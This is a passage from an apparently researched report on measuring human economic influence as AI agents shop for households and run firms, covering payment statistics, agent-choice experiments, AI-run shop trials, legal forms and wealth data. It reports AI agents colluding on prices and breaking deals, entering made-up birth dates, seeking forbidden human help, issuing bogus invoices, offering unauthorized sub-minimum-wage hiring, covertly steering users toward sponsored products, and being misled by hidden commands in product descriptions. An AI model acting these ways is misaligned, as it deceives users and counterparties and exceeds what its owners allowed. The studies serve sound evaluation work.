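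Visa and the data firm Artemis used a different filter to remove wash and test activity, such as people trading with themselves to inflate the numbers. That left $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions by April 21, 2026. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply about 14 cents. In a later version of the analysis, the total was $19 million, and about 4,000 wallets accounted for roughly 90% of it, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

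Much of the raw count of x402 transactions is artificial traffic. According to Four Pillars, Artemis classified an average of 64% of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026 as gamed, and 90% on the worst day. Artemis keeps its exact method secret so that traders can't work around it, so outsiders can't check it.

Even the unfiltered total that had passed through x402 by September equals only about three minutes of online shopping during the busiest hours of Cyber Monday, when Adobe estimates that shoppers spent about $17.5 million a minute.

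### How agents choose

For human influence, the amount that agents buy matters less than whether they buy what people want. Several experiments have tested what sways them.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products per page in two rows. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. AI agents then chose a product for a typical shopper.

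All three main models tested preferred the top row, but they differed on columns. GPT-4.1 favored the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was moved from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce these preferences.

Labels also affected the agents' choices. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, a "Sponsored" tag lowered that chance to between 8% and 9%, while an "Overall Pick" tag raised it to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. Sellers could also gain by rewriting their descriptions for the agent. When another AI system did this without inventing features, the product's market share rose by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by almost 24 points.

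In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such effects in money. They gave a model two nearly identical products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, the claim that a product was a bestseller chosen by over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on $130 headphones. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8%. For Claude Sonnet, the same two sentences were worth less than 2% each, partly because that model reacted more strongly to price. Responding to the bestseller claim isn't necessarily a mistake, since a real bestseller may also be a better product, but the customer never sees how much more the agent was willing to pay because of it.

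In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' AI agents negotiated with restaurants' agents. Each simulated customer required particular dishes and amenities. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other order was worth nothing. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 gained $22 when the order met every requirement and lost $18 when the restaurant lacked the required parking.

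When the agents received the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But all the models tended to accept the first offer they received. In the mildest case, the first offer was accepted 60% of the time and the third 13%, while some models always accepted the first. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

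In some tests, a restaurant's description contained hidden commands or fake awards. These often misled GPT-4o and two small open models, but almost never misled Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have replaced most of the models in these three studies, so some of the weaknesses may already be gone. The differences between models are likely to matter for longer, because they mean that what people buy can depend on which agent they use.

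### Whether people notice

These biases would matter less if people checked their agents' choices carefully. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people each chose an e-book to keep. A random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". With a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61% did. When the chatbot's users saw a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning, 56% still chose a sponsored book, a difference that could be due to chance.

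Fewer than a quarter of those who talked to the promoting chatbot without a warning reported any bias. They were also about as likely as the search users to keep their book rather than take a dollar. That doesn't prove the book suited them equally well. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) stresses that which product a user selects doesn't measure how much the user benefits. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points.

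People also failed to notice when a weaker agent negotiated for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and let AI agents trade their belongings without approving individual deals. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents agreed on 186 trades worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, some people had a weaker model. The stronger model earned about $2.70 more as a seller and paid about $2.50 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. But people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference, although the agents followed some other instructions, such as a request to negotiate like a cowboy.

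### The case that agents strengthen buyers

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that the cost of using markets shapes how people organize business. To use a market, buyers have to find sellers, compare prices, negotiate and check that they got what they paid for. An AI agent can do much of this for the price of some computing power. It can ask dozens of sellers for quotes at once, keep negotiating for months, and read the contract terms that people skip.

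Suppose plumbers charge between $100 and $200 for a job, with every price in that range equally likely. The lowest of n quotes is then, on average:

100 + 100 ÷ (n + 1) dollars

If each quote takes $10 worth of a person's time, it makes sense to get two and pay about $133. If an agent can get a quote for 10 cents, it makes sense to get 31 and pay about $103. Plumbers then lose business if they charge more than they need to, and buyers' preferences have a stronger effect on what sellers offer. On this view, agents increase human influence. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to invest more in what consumers want and less in what marketing can persuade them to buy.

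The example only works if the agent compares the quotes. An agent that takes the first offer pays $150 on average. Its owner may still be satisfied, because searching personally would have cost $133 plus $20 worth of time. Shahidi and colleagues likewise expect people to accept decisions of equal or lower quality when this saves enough effort. If most buyers settle for the first offer, plumbers gain more from answering quickly than from lowering their prices. Each household's decision is reasonable, but buyers' preferences then have less effect on the market.

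### The case that agents replace buyers' preferences

People can't tell an agent everything they want, so it has to guess the rest. The result depends more on the agent when it has more to guess. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the seller cares mostly about price and speed, with buying one, where the buyer may care about dozens of things.

Allouah and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose one brand of fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time from the same selection. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the new version divided its choices among products quite differently and preferred the top row instead of the bottom one. If many households used that model, some sellers would suddenly lose customers even though shoppers' preferences hadn't changed.

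Who provides the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring themselves from those that a shop or platform provides. A platform's own agent may work better on that platform, but the platform can profit by steering customers toward certain products. Customers could switch to an independent agent, as long as platforms don't block it. Either case can therefore be right, depending on how well agents know their users' preferences, whose interests they serve, and how easily people can replace them.

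### Algorithmic trading as a precedent

Stock markets have relied on automated decisions for decades. By common estimates, high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, has often accounted for around half of US share trading. Other programs carry out people's instructions. For example, a pension fund may decide to sell $100 million of shares and let an algorithm choose the timing and size of each trade. If that algorithm counts as an AI agent, the whole sale meets the definition of agent-directed spending because the algorithm chooses the timing, even though people decided to sell.

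Trading volume can also greatly overstate how much machines change. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 stock index futures contracts in 14 seconds, according to a joint report by US market regulators. This was about half of all trading in those contracts during that time, but it increased the traders' holdings by only about 200 contracts. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, like agents in a long payment chain.

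Automated trading shows that machines can handle much of a market's activity while people still decide what to own. It is weaker evidence that people will keep similar control when AI agents shop for them. An investor's instructions are often simple, such as selling at the best available price, and account statements show whether the trades took place. Exchanges can also halt trading, and an automatic five-second pause helped end the fall in futures prices in 2010. A household that tells its agent to buy healthy food has given a much vaguer instruction and may never find out which options the agent rejected.

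### The reading in the two invented economies

AI agents direct 60% of spending in both invented economies, so the indicator fails the discrimination test. We would expect a high share if agents were so good that people trusted them with everything, but also if people had lost control of them.

Counting only unreviewed spending could rank economies in the wrong order. Suppose people in economy A trust their agents and review only 10 of the 60 percentage points of spending that agents direct, while people in B are suspicious and review 40. Unreviewed spending is then 50% in A and 20% in B, which suggests that people have more influence in B. But the e-book experiment shows how people could approve most purchases and still buy what somebody else wanted them to.

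Spending that goes against people's stated wishes is a better candidate, because instructions take effect in A but not in B. Suppose households' instructions cover 1,000 purchases in each economy. In A, 20 of these purchases go against the instructions, mostly through misunderstandings, compared with 400 in B. The departure rate is 2% in A and 40% in B.

Measuring how often agents buy what people ask for would require records from banks or sellers, because an agent can record a request and then ignore it. The measure would also miss wishes that people never express, and it would not show when an agent had shaped a request. For example, if a household asked for a sponsored product after its agent had praised it for ten minutes, the purchase would still count as matching the household's request.

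Household purchases are also only part of the economy. In a variant of B, people could do all their own shopping while agents direct only the 120 units spent on AI operations. Agents would still direct 60% of spending, but the departure rate for households would be zero. To detect the loss of influence, statisticians would also have to compare business spending with what owners had asked for.

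## Firms run by AI systems

An AI system that manages a company can decide what to sell, whom to hire and what to do with the profits, whereas an AI agent that shops for a household works within someone else's budget. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. News reports already describe some shops as "run by AI", but the phrase can mean several things, and each needs its own statistic.

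### What "run by AI" can mean

| Meaning | Possible statistic | What existing data show |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has few or no employees | revenue per employee | revenue and payroll, but not what does the work |
| AI handles daily management, such as orders, prices and schedules | share of business revenue that such firms earn | revenue, but not who manages |
| AI makes the major decisions on investment, hiring and strategy | share of logged decisions | almost nothing, because any logs are private |
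| No human controls the legal entity | number of registered entities | a list of companies, often without owners or managers |

We use "AI-run firm" for a business in which AI systems make the routine management decisions, whatever its size or legal form.

The US Census Bureau's nonemployer statistics, which come mostly from tax records, counted nearly 30 million businesses without paid employees in 2022. Most belong to self-employed people such as drivers, freelancers and landlords, and many millions of these businesses existed long before AI agents. The data could show a jump in the receipts of software companies without staff, but not whether AI or hired contractors did the work.

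Revenue per employee also depends on how much a firm buys from others. A wholesaler with two employees that buys goods for $9.8 million and sells them for $10 million has revenue of $5 million per employee, but adds only $100,000 of value per employee. Value added per hour of work would be a better measure, but it is labor productivity for a single firm, so it also rises with ordinary productivity growth.

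Statisticians would need a survey to estimate the share of revenue that AI-run firms earn, because tax forms don't record who sets prices or orders stock. They would also need a cut-off for counting a firm as AI-run. If AI handles a retailer's orders and schedules while a manager sets the prices, an all-or-nothing count would include either all of the retailer's revenue or none of it.

The share of logged decisions made by AI depends on how statisticians weight them. Suppose AI places 9,990 orders of $100 each in a year, and people approve ten investments of $1 million each. AI's share is 99.9% if every decision counts equally, but about 9% if decisions are weighted by the money involved.

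Business registers are even less informative about control. To form a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware, the founder has to file little more than the company's name, an office address and the name of an agent who accepts legal papers. The register doesn't have to list owners or managers, so it can't show that a company has none. Britain's register does list directors, but a listed director may approve whatever an AI system proposes.

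### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A version of the AI model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. The first phase lasted about a month, Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a shop.

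Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase. The organizers used newer models, added software to track customers, and always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and it rarely had a week with a loss. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before it promised anything.

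The organizers also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, which was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so a second AI system that approves decisions is not necessarily an independent check.

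Claudius ran the shop day to day, but people could and did overrule it. People still delivered the goods and stocked the shelves, and they approved purchases because Claudius had no access to a payment system. They also prevented several mistakes. Both AI managers were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered another employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although that was below California's minimum wage and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

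### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how well an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. People set the goal and the rules but take no part during the simulated year.

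The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was first with about $15,500, and Claude Opus 5 was second with about $11,200. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the top model's score. The top score has risen by about $820 a month. At that pace, AI would take almost five more years to match the human estimate, though progress could speed up.

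In another version, several models run competing vending machines and can email one another. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Real competitors that agreed on a minimum price would usually be breaking the law, and their owners might be held responsible even if only AI systems had made the agreement.

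### Real businesses in 2026

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and left the rest to an AI agent called Luna, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. It also chooses the products and prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive.

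Andon Market's website describes the shop as "AI-owned" and names Luna as its owner. But Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. If the shop were a separate company, it could appear in the nonemployer statistics even though two people worked there full time.

In August, news outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) explains that Luna issued warnings and recommended the dismissal, but people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A decision log could attribute the firing to AI or to people, depending on whether it recorded the recommendation or the approval.

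Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the shop was losing money and had no customers when a reporter visited in September.

Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and gave an AI agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in an oven, where they would probably have exploded. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's strangest purchases, according to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

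For a trial that began on November 30, three AI models each started five online businesses. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and web hosting. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports these results:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

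Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that all fifteen businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each, excluding the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent little. The rules allowed no human help, but Astra asked for it 21 times. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, while Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. The models had only three days to build a business, so the losses don't show how they would do over a year.

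Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial with fewer rules and worse results. Seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and spent about $3,200, mostly on their own computing. They also sent strangers invoices for $12,431, which the researchers canceled. A statistic based on invoices rather than payments would have counted that amount as revenue from firms with no employees.

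### Who signs, owns and answers

The AI managers in these trials had no legal standing. An AI system can't own a shop, sign a lease in its own name or employ anyone, so a person or company must do these things. A Delaware corporation must also have human directors. LLCs are more flexible because they don't need a board, and their members (owners) can largely decide how to run the company.

When a company causes harm, it is liable, and its owners normally lose no more than they invested. Courts can make owners pay more if they used the company for fraud or gave it far too little money. But Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that the law rarely holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. If an owner's only instruction to an AI agent is to make $1 million, it may be hard to say who should answer for what the agent does.

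The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that US law already permits companies without any human member. In outline, it would work like this:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The company's operating agreement states that it will act as a particular piece of software determines.
3. The person transfers money to the company and then withdraws as a member.

The company now has no members, but its agreement is still in force. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for about 90 days. Bayern argues that the agreement can override this rule in some states, or that two companies could own each other. Critics doubt that courts would accept such arrangements, which remain largely untested. The company might also struggle to open a bank account, because US banks have to verify who their customers are. If the arrangement did work, an ordinary company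 register might not show that the last member had left.

### The proposal for AI corporations

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. AI systems would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it and disclose their ownership. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

An AI manager would receive a digital master key and could issue more limited keys to other AI systems, such as one for purchases of up to $100. Before accepting an order, a supplier could check in a public registry that the key was genuine and covered the purchase. Each action would leave a record that investigators could trace to the company and its owner. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to guard their keys carefully, because they would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals.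 They think the law should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps when they deal with the public.

Such a registry would give statisticians their first direct count of AI-run legal entities, and its records could show what share of decisions AI made. The number of A-corps would mean little on its own, since one owner could register several, so their combined revenue would be more informative.

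One objection to the proposal is that successful A-corps could come to control much of the economy and speed up gradual disempowerment. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the income from automation may well go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. People could still vote, and could ban AI from critical sectors or limit the size of A-corps that lack a good record.

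This reply is stronger on income than on influence. Redistribution could prevent absolute disempowerment, but not relative disempowerment. The reply relies on elections and regulation to protect people's influence, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments might also become less responsive once they no longer depend on people's work and taxes.

Even a company owned entirely by humans may not be run entirely for human goals. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might find it profitable to let their AI managers use some of the company's assets for the AIs' own goals, as a kind of salary. The registry would still list the company as entirely human-owned.

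### How AI could change the size of firms

Economists have long asked why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. Most of their answers involve human limits: managers can absorb only so much information, people can't easily pass on everything they know, and employees may work less hard when nobody is watching. Hadfield and Koh argue that these limits may not apply to AI agents, because agents can share information almost instantly and developers could design them not to shirk.

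AI agents could help firms grow in two ways. A firm could use the data its agents generate as they work to improve every copy of them, which would favor firms that already produce the most. Firms could also enter unrelated industries more easily if agents' skills carried over and coordination cost less. In one model that Hadfield and Koh describe, falling coordination costs cause a sudden shift from many specialized firms to a few large ones active in many industries. They caution that large firms don't necessarily have market power or harm consumers.

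A few firms could therefore account for most AI-run business, and a count of firms would miss this. Deals between separate companies could also become transfers within a single firm, which wouldn't appear in market data.

AI may also change who has the final say within a firm. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model in which several decision-makers review a choice in turn, and each can correct a mistake or introduce a new one. The one with the highest ratio of corrections to new mistakes should go last:

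ratio = chance of correcting a mistake ÷ chance of introducing one

Suppose 20% of a firm's investment proposals are mistaken. A human manager corrects 60% of the mistaken proposals but spoils 5% of the good ones, so the ratio of the two rates is 12. An early AI system corrects 40% and spoils 10%, a ratio of 4. If both review every proposal in turn, 12% of final decisions are wrong when the human goes last, compared with 16% when the AI goes last.

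If a later system corrects 90% of mistakes and spoils only 3% of good proposals, its ratio is 30. In that case, 6.5% of decisions are wrong when the human has the final say and 3.8% when the AI does. With no human involved, 4.4% are wrong, which is still fewer than when the human has the final say. A firm under competitive pressure would therefore have a reason to take the final say away from people.

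The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. An owner might keep an unprofitable branch open because it matters to her hometown. A system that maximizes profit would treat this as a mistake to correct, but the owner would want the final say so that she can make such choices.

### What a count of AI-run firms would miss

Consider two more invented firms:

| | One-person firm | Large firm |
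|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3 million | $6 billion |
| People who work there | 1 | 20,000 |
| Revenue per person | $3 million | $300,000 |
| Routine decisions that AI makes | 98% | 60% |
| Major decisions that people formally approve | all | all |
| AI proposals that people changed or rejected | 12 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Although the one-person firm looks far more automated, its owner decides what to sell, turns down work she dislikes and keeps the profit. Without AI agents, she might have been an employee with little say in any of this. At the large firm, a full human board meets every month and approves whatever the company's systems propose, yet formal measures of voting power would show the directors in complete control.

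The last row is more informative than the others but still inconclusive. A board may approve everything because the proposals are excellent, because the systems have learned what it likes, or because the directors no longer understand the business well enough to object.

Counts of AI-run firms fail the discrimination test in the same way. Suppose shareholders' votes take effect in economy A but not in economy B. AI-run firms could still earn 80% of business revenue in both economies, and people could own all of those firms, so the revenue share and the ownership share would be the same in both.

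A useful count would have to record at least the following for each firm:

- who sets its aims, and whether anyone can still change them
- who can stop it, how long that takes, and when someone last tried
- who receives the surplus, through dividends, pay, taxes or further spending on AI
- which major decisions AI proposed, approved or carried out, and how much money they involved
- what happened after people overruled a decision

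By these criteria, people still have a lot of influence over Andon Market. Andon Labs set up the experiment, employs the staff and holds the lease. A company without members might be pursuing aims its founder fixed years ago, with no owner to receive its profits and nobody with authority to stop it. A count of AI-run businesses could include both firms despite this difference.

Who receives the surplus matters even if every firm seems efficient. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. If buyers can't tell well-functioning machines from ones that copy themselves faster, the fast copiers take over. Eventually all production goes into making more AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This is an extreme theoretical result, but firms in such an economy could report that their sales to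 one another were growing even as human consumption fell.

Companies hold most of the information needed for such a count and can usually keep it confidential. Hadfield and Koh argue that regulators may need access to more of what AI developers now keep secret, and a count of AI-run firms would raise the same issue for ordinary businesses. Firms could also manipulate what they report, as banks have tended to do with financial stress tests. A company that wanted to appear under human control could have a director sign off on every AI decision without reading any of them.

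## Who owns the capital

Even if AI runs a company, its profits normally belong to people. Most people own little and live mainly on their pay, so it matters more who owns capital as pay shrinks relative to output. A group's share of total income is:

group's income share = (labor share × its part of all pay) + (capital share × its part of all capital income)

Suppose the poorer half of a population receives 20% of all pay and 2% of all capital income. At a labor share of 60%, it gets 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2% = 12.8% of total income. If the labor share falls to 45%, as in the invented economies A and B, the poorer half gets 10.1%. But if output doubles from 100 to 200 at the same time, its income rises 58%, from 12.8 to 20.2, while the richer half's income rises 106%.

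If the poorer half receives 20% of pay and 2% of capital income, each percentage-point fall in labor's share of total income lowers the poorer half's share by 0.18 points. If labor's share fell to zero, the poorer half would get only 2% of total income, and output would have to reach 6.4 times its original level before they earned as much as they did at the start. If they also received 20% of capital income, changes in labor's share would not affect their share of total income.

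### How statisticians measure wealth

Capital income is hard to trace to households, partly because companies keep much of their profit. Researchers therefore often measure wealth, which is what a household owns minus what it owes.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve surveys a sample of families every three years, most recently in 2025. It also publishes quarterly estimates called the Distributional Financial Accounts. According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, its staff produce them in three steps:

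1. Adjust the survey data to cover the same assets and debts as the Fed's national totals for households.
2. Estimate each group's assets and debts for the quarters between surveys, and forecast them for the quarters after the latest survey.
3. Calculate each group's share of every kind of asset and debt, and apply those shares to the national totals.

If the survey implies that a group owns half of all stocks, and the national total is $60 trillion, the accounts assign that group $30 trillion.

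*The Distributional Financial Accounts* notes that the estimates come out about 11 weeks after a quarter ends, while other sources typically lag by several years. But the newest figures can rest partly on forecasts of who owns what. FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) series put the bottom half's share of stocks at 1.1% for the first quarter in the June release and 0.6% for the second quarter in the September release. The bottom half is unlikely to have lost almost half its share in three months, so most of the difference is probably a revision.

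Economists can also estimate wealth from tax returns by dividing the income an asset produces by a rate of return. A household that reports $40,000 of interest has $1 million in savings if it earns 4%, but $2 million if it earns 2%. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman used this method in 2016 and found a steep rise in wealth concentration. Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick later found a considerably smaller rise after allowing for the higher interest rates that rich people tend to earn.

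The three methods also differ in what they include:

| | Survey | Distributional accounts | Tax data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional pensions | left out | estimated | estimated from pay and pension income |
| Private companies | owners' own valuations | survey data, adjusted to national totals | estimated from reported profits |
| Foreign owners of US assets | left out | left out | left out |

Citing the 2025 survey, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that the richest tenth of households hold nearly three-quarters of all wealth, according to IANS's *US* (2026). The distributional accounts give about 69%. Differences in how the two sources count traditional pensions probably explain part of the gap. These pensions promise a retirement income but have no personal account that a member could sell. Counting them makes wealth look more equal because many middle-class families have them.

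Private companies are a problem for every method because their shares have no daily market price. If a founder owns a fifth of an AI startup and a new funding round raises its valuation from $5 billion to $10 billion, the founder is $1 billion richer on paper. A survey might not record this gain for years.

All three methods leave out foreign owners because they count only a country's own households. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated in 2020 that foreign investors owned about 40% of US corporate stock. The US figures therefore can't show who would receive a large part of American companies' profits from AI, or how people would fare in countries that own little of the world's AI industry.

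### The latest figures

These are the shares for the second quarter of 2026:

| Group of US households | Share of wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | about 11% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The wealth shares come from *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026), and the top 1%'s share of stocks comes from *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (International Business Times, 2026). Both sources use the distributional accounts. The stock figures exclude pensions and retirement accounts. The top 10% own 88% of stocks by this measure, or about 82% if retirement accounts are included, according to *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026).

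The top 1% is about 1.4 million households with at least $12 million each, and it held only 22.5% of wealth in 1990, according to Kiowa County Press' *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*. Beren reports that the bottom half's share peaked at 4.1% in 1992 and fell below 1% after the housing crash. Most of the bottom half's wealth is in mortgaged homes, so it depends more on house prices than on AI companies' profits.

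Whether the rich are pulling away depends on the comparison. The wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while the rest of the top 1% gained 68%, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026). But the bottom half had the largest percentage gain of any group, according to *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026). The bottom half started from so little that its total wealth is still only about $4 trillion, compared with about $28 trillion for the top 0.1%.

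Income and wealth can also move in opposite directions. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that, after inflation, median family income rose 7% between the 2022 and 2025 surveys while average income fell 6%, so income inequality narrowed slightly. Rugaber's *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the median wealth of the richest tenth of families rose 31% to $3.6 million over the same period.

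### What a fall in share prices does to the figures

Much of the recent rise in the top 1%'s share of wealth comes from higher stock prices. The share leveled off in the late 2010s and early 2020s, before three years of stock market gains pushed it to 31.7% by the third quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). Household wealth rose by $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, and stocks accounted for $10.7 trillion of that, according to Megaw's *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (2026).

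AI shares then fell in the autumn. The Nasdaq 100, an index with many large technology companies, stood at 30,928 in the market data accompanying *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026), from October 10. By the time of Liverance's article on November 22, it had fallen 17% to 25,680, and the broader S&P 500 had fallen about 10%.

In the second quarter, households had about $186 trillion of wealth, including about $65 trillion in stocks and mutual funds outside retirement accounts. The top 1% had about $60.5 trillion, including nearly $33 trillion in stocks. If stock prices fell by 10% and nothing else changed, the top 1% would lose roughly $3.3 trillion and households as a whole would lose roughly $6.5 trillion. The top 1%'s share of wealth would drop from 32.5% to roughly 31.8%.

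That would undo nearly all of the rise since the third quarter of 2025, although every household would own as many shares as before. Stocks in retirement accounts would also lose value, which would make the drop somewhat smaller.

Stock prices matter more than they used to because stocks are a larger share of household wealth. They made up a record 33% at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Stock prices reflect expected profits, so if investors expect AI to replace workers, measured concentration can rise years before it does, and fall again if they change their minds. Analysts could remove this effect by calculating what each group's holdings would be worth at fixed prices.

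### Would full automation make ownership more unequal?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth becomes concentrated when the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate. In a talk transcribed in Amara's *New thoughts on capital in the twenty-first century*, he adds that a larger gap leads to more, but not unlimited, concentration.

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in "Capital in the 22nd Century" that Piketty was probably wrong about the past but may be right about a fully automated future. In the past, machines needed workers, so more investment raised wages and lowered the return on capital, which kept inequality in check. Machines that can do all the work would remove this check. People also can't save from their wages if nobody will hire them, so those who own no capital would have no way to start acquiring it.

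Suppose two families live entirely on a 10% return on their assets. The rich family has $10 million and saves three-quarters of its income, so its wealth grows by 7.5% a year. The other family has $500,000 and saves a fifth, so its wealth grows by 2%. The rich family starts out 20 times as wealthy and is about 163 times as wealthy after 40 years.

If both families saved the same fraction, the ratio would stay at 20. Full automation therefore doesn't make ownership more unequal by itself. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to grow because rich people save more of their income and tend to earn higher returns. One reason for the higher returns is that many fast-growing companies stay private, so small investors can't easily buy shares. Trammell and Patel think essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality is a highly progressive tax on capital or capital income, coordinated between countries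 so that capital can't move to countries with lower taxes.

People may keep earning wages, for the reasons Restrepo and Bara give, and so be able to keep saving. Large fortunes also tend to break up as heirs divide, spend or donate them. In the example, the rich family's wealth grows almost ninefold in 30 years. If three heirs then split it, each still has 2.9 times the original fortune, while an only child in the other family inherits 1.8 times that family's original wealth, so division slows the trend but doesn't reverse it. Trammell and Patel add that a more stable world, in which people can control what happens to their wealth after they die, would have fewer of the wars and reckless heirs that used to destroy fortunes.

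The less wealthy family's assets still more than double in 40 years. This is reassuring about its living standards but less so about its influence, because the two families may compete for the same land or try to influence the same politicians.

The argument also depends on the assumption that owners keep control of what they own. Mowshowitz rejects this assumption. If he is right, a ranking of human owners could become less and less useful for identifying who decides what the economy produces.

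### Barr's two scenarios

In the November speech, Barr described two ways AI could affect inequality, without predicting either. In the first, competition makes AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as Reuters quotes it, and small businesses gain skills and information that they couldn't afford before. In the second, a few AI companies dominate. Their owners and managers become much richer, smaller businesses struggle to get comparable technology, and labor's share of income keeps falling.

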